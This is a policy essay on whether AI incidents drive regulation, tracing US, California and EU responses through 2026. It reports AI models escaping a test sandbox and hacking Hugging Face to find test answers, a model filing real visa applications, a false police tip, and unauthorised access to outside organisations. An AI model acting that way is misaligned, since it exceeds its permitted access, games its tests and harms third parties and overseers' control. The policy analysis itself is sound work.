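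In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that hoping for a disaster is callous and won't work. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals report the deaths separately and blame power cuts or faulty software. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people doubt the findings. Elmore concludes that people recognise a warning only if someone has already taught them what it would mean.

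People can prepare for a disaster without hoping for one, so the moral objection applies more to the hoping than to the preparing. The practical objection is stronger, and the success of the well-prepared American earthquake specialists supports it, although television viewers needed little preparation to understand oil-covered birds. Prior persuasion matters most when the cause is hard to see, as it often will be with software.

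Timing is also a problem. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up. Campaigners who treat every chatbot failure as a crisis may be ignored later. Waiting for an unmistakable disaster is also risky. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. People could then dismiss the warning as irrelevant to stronger systems.

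Small incidents can be useful even if they don't alarm the public. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The accident led to no treaty, but after Chernobyl the industry used the institute as a model for a worldwide association. AI developers could likewise use minor failures to improve reporting and inspection, and campaigners could save their political demands for larger incidents.

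The most serious objection is that a shock may speed AI development up. Perry and Uuk call AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed Americans and led their government to spend far more on space technology. They warn that such events can encourage arms races. A harmful event could have the same effect. *Will there be warning shots?* suggests that if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that they had to hurry to build better defences. Anthropic made a milder version of this argument after it disrupted an AI-run hacking campaign in 2025, saying that the abilities the attackers had misused were also crucial for defence. The argument may be correct in some cases, which makes it harder for advocates of restraint to answer.

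### Preparing proposals in advance

The usual reply to these objections is that the response to a crisis depends on what people have prepared. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that "only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change" and that the response depends on "the ideas that are lying around". The post applies this to proposals outside the Overton window, the range of policies considered politically acceptable. It advises advocates to wait for an opening, work out how policymakers will see the crisis, and let weak opportunities pass to avoid looking like cranks. When a suitable crisis comes, it says, they should point out that they predicted it and present finished proposals.

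The post's examples include the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress passed about three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Federal Reserve, summed up the period as "plan beats no plan". One reader objected that the second Trump administration had made many radical changes without any crisis. That is a good counterexample to Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change, but a weaker objection to the advice about having a plan.

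Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, the international equivalent of the binder. Governments would agree on the main obligations and wording in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until later. The drafts would come in separate parts so negotiators could choose the ones that suited the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and developers to have tested ways of shutting a model down.

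Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of refrigerant gases called HFCs. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. This shows that a draft can remain useful until political conditions change. But no sudden disaster led to the amendment, so it is weaker evidence that governments will adopt a prepared treaty in a crisis.

Any group can prepare proposals before a crisis. Another reader of the Friedman post warned that a policymaker in a crisis should expect many binders of proposals, from groups that differ widely in honesty and in how well they predict events. After a serious AI incident, policymakers would probably receive both a proposal to restrict the most capable models and a defence contractor's plan to buy more of them.

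## How governments have responded to AI incidents

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put AI on the agenda in Washington and Brussels within months, although it harmed nobody and so does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. President Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight in 2023. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group under Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office and that Congress did little with the recommendations. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator.

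Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame Schumer, who held much of the Senate's work on AI in private. They objected at the time, so they are not neutral. Still, private meetings favour people who already have access and give outsiders little chance to use a burst of public attention.

### Laws made without an accident

ChatGPT had a more lasting effect in Europe, where a bill already existed. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after a white paper and a public consultation, to protect people's rights and give the EU common rules for AI products. No accident prompted it. After ChatGPT's release, legislators strengthened the rules for general-purpose models, which member states had already begun to discuss. The Act became law in 2024.

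In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Supporters of both laws argued mainly from harms they expected in the future. California's path fits Kingdon's idea of softening well, because the vetoed bill made the main proposals familiar before SB 53 arrived. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

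By the start of 2026, the EU and two American states had binding rules for the most capable models, and no disaster had prompted them.

### July 2026: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

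The damage was small. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Congress reacted quickly at first. By July 23 members of the House had a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so its sponsors had probably done some of the work already, and the idea was at least as old as SB 1047. The bill put the problem on the agenda, but Congress did not pass it.

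The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. In August the White House gave a handful of companies an outline of a voluntary framework for AI security but did not publish it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked to see it.

### September: a resignation and several rival bills

The next burst of activity in the Senate began after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in early September and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public with their fears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all asked for more government oversight.

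Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were soon negotiating a bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people close to the talks who said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, including any stricter ones.

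Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three other proposals from senators: Kennedy's kill switch, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Stanciuc found no date for a vote on any of them. Hawley, a Republican, had introduced his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. The two have since told Senate leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. This is close to Kingdon's expectation that people with a finished proposal will attach it to a new problem.

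The most powerful Republicans were unmoved. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not "smother American innovation". The House was also about to recess for six weeks, until after the November elections. On September 16 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut". By September 29 the negotiations had stalled, as they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

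That same day, Trump received AI executives at the White House. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord committing them to safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes these commitments as voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day. Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI three weeks earlier and had invited Altman, who declined. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2020 had asked fellow researchers which AI warning shots were plausible. He wanted a law requiring developers to give outsiders their incident logs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, asked for independent researchers to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.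 LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, also reports that the law professor Paul Ohm favoured strict liability for serious injuries, meaning that a developer would pay whether or not it had been careless. Ohm was concerned that hacking laws generally require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when no human decided to hack anyone.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy planned a bill to impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack others. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing were less interested in penalties. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Rick Scott and Joni Ernst on the need to keep up with China. Democrats asked for mandatory standards.

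Some critics distrusted the companies' motives for requesting regulation. Hawley complained that the companies "want to write all the regulations" while also seeking an exemption from antitrust law. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term to dismiss Amodei's later plan for legislation. Hawley wanted tougher rules, while Sacks was defending an administration that wanted few.

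California enacted two binding AI laws in early September, while Congress was still arguing. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. He signed them less than two months after the Hugging Face incident, but legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, and the main dates in them are January 2028 and January 2029.

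### October to December: reports, deadlines and an election

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had acted outside a test in a different way. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In another case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

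Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the federal response. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and asked an official to design a process for this. Three agencies responsible for standards and cybersecurity then published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies define a control incident as a serious action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaches its operator's limits or weakens human oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company. They also define near misses and ask companies to share information about both kinds of event.

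The White House said that incidents "must" be reported, but Congress had passed no AI law requiring it. California's SB 53 already required reporting, but it mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover an incident involving a few stray visa forms. The federal definition of an incident is broader, but reporting under it is voluntary.

The European Commission could use an existing law, as its AI Office had gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face incident and a separate one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. The office sent them because it considered the documents the companies had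 volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The case is legally difficult because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission will probably argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

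In the United States, the November elections changed the politics of AI more than any incident had. Democrats won both chambers, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked the candidates for a plan they could start on their first day. Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, answered with a plan in which he cited recent hacking (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and many people dislike data centres because of electricity bills and water use, so the result is weak evidence that voters are worried about rogue agents.

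In early December, members of Congress had three detailed bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that none would override stronger state laws, unlike the September draft. They consider SAFE the strongest, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

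The table gives the position in the first week of December 2026.

| Measure | Kind of response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| House kill switch bill (July) | Agenda | Not enacted |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (September) | Binding law | Signed, with dates in 2028 and 2029 |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft (September) | Agenda | Stalled before the elections |
| White House accord (September) | Voluntary | Companies to hire auditors by December 31 |
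| Senate hearing on rogue agents (September) | Agenda | Held; no law followed |
| Federal practices on incidents (October) | Voluntary | Published |
| EU requests for information (October) | Enforcement of an earlier law | Formal investigations reportedly in preparation |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER (December) | Agenda | Proposals |

Congress had enacted none of the frontier AI bills. Some of the voluntary measures may be stronger than they look, because companies that depend on the government's goodwill may find its requests hard to refuse. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR, which would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the accord has obvious gaps. For example, it sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors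 to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The incidents by Birkland's criteria

The Hugging Face incident meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden from the public's point of view, and nothing quite like it had happened before. It did slight harm to a few companies, but Birkland also counts events that reveal the possibility of greater harm, and OpenAI said this one did. OpenAI's later report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

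It caused no visible harm. Nobody was injured, and no shops or hospitals were out of action. At the hearing, Hawley had to use hypothetical examples of agents that crash an emergency room or shut down a bank. The visa applications were even less visible, and since the department processed none of them, they are hard to describe as a disaster.

The two companies' incidents differ most in how they were disclosed. The public first learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced it before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's models. An OpenAI team had seen agents gain unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious it was. Anthropic chose when to tell the public about the visa applications and wrote the first account itself, roughly five months after the earliest filings. The visa applications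 therefore fail the condition that policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at the same time as insiders.

OpenAI also described its own accident in dramatic terms and then lobbied Congress for safety legislation, something Birkland's oil companies had avoided. This made the incident harder to ignore, but it also let the company suggest what lesson to draw, including that defenders should have better access to powerful models. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Fortune (2026) reported that rival AI executives were demanding details that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face's chief executive drew a different lesson, that safety work should happen in the open.

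Unlike hurricanes, AI had prepared bills and organised groups, but there was no agreed remedy. By December legislators had proposed licensing, liability, a kill switch and an outright ban, and disagreed about whether federal law should override state law. Congress had known the main options for dealing with oil spills for years before the *Exxon Valdez*, but it was still producing new options for AI.

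### What the incidents caused

Much of what happened after July would probably have happened anyway. California's two laws were already before the legislature. The Senate negotiations began seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but the people involved attributed them to a resignation, which is not a focusing event because it harmed nobody. The voluntary federal practices appeared about a week after Anthropic's disclosure, but three agencies can rarely write joint guidance that fast, so they had probably started earlier.

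The incidents are much more likely to have caused the investigations. Hawley's inquiry and hearing were about the Hugging Face hack, the Commission's questions were about what the two companies' models had done, and the White House demanded immediate reports because of Anthropic's disclosure. None of these is a new law. The incidents gave officials a reason to ask questions and, in Europe, to try out powers that legislators had created without an accident to prompt them.

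### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

A federal law will need votes from both parties, and *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, provides some evidence on how likely that is. It surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties differed on methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight.

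The study also followed several state bills. Idaho's Republican legislature voted unanimously to open up the software that assesses defendants before trial, after the sponsor stopped talking about racial bias and focused on transparency. A Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a stricter Colorado bill on facial recognition won Republican support, perhaps because six academics testified for it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties agree more easily on new technical problems than on ones they already fight about, and that agreement has become harder since 2022.

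Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, and the survey took place before ChatGPT existed, so it is a poor guide to opinion in 2026. Recent events still seem to fit its findings. AI agents escaping from tests are a new kind of problem on which the parties have no settled position, and Hawley has found Democratic partners for two bills about it. The disagreement at the hearing was over compulsory rules, as the survey would suggest.

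SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and December's other two bills have none. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 seats in the new one, so a bill would need at least four Republican votes. Trump could then veto it.
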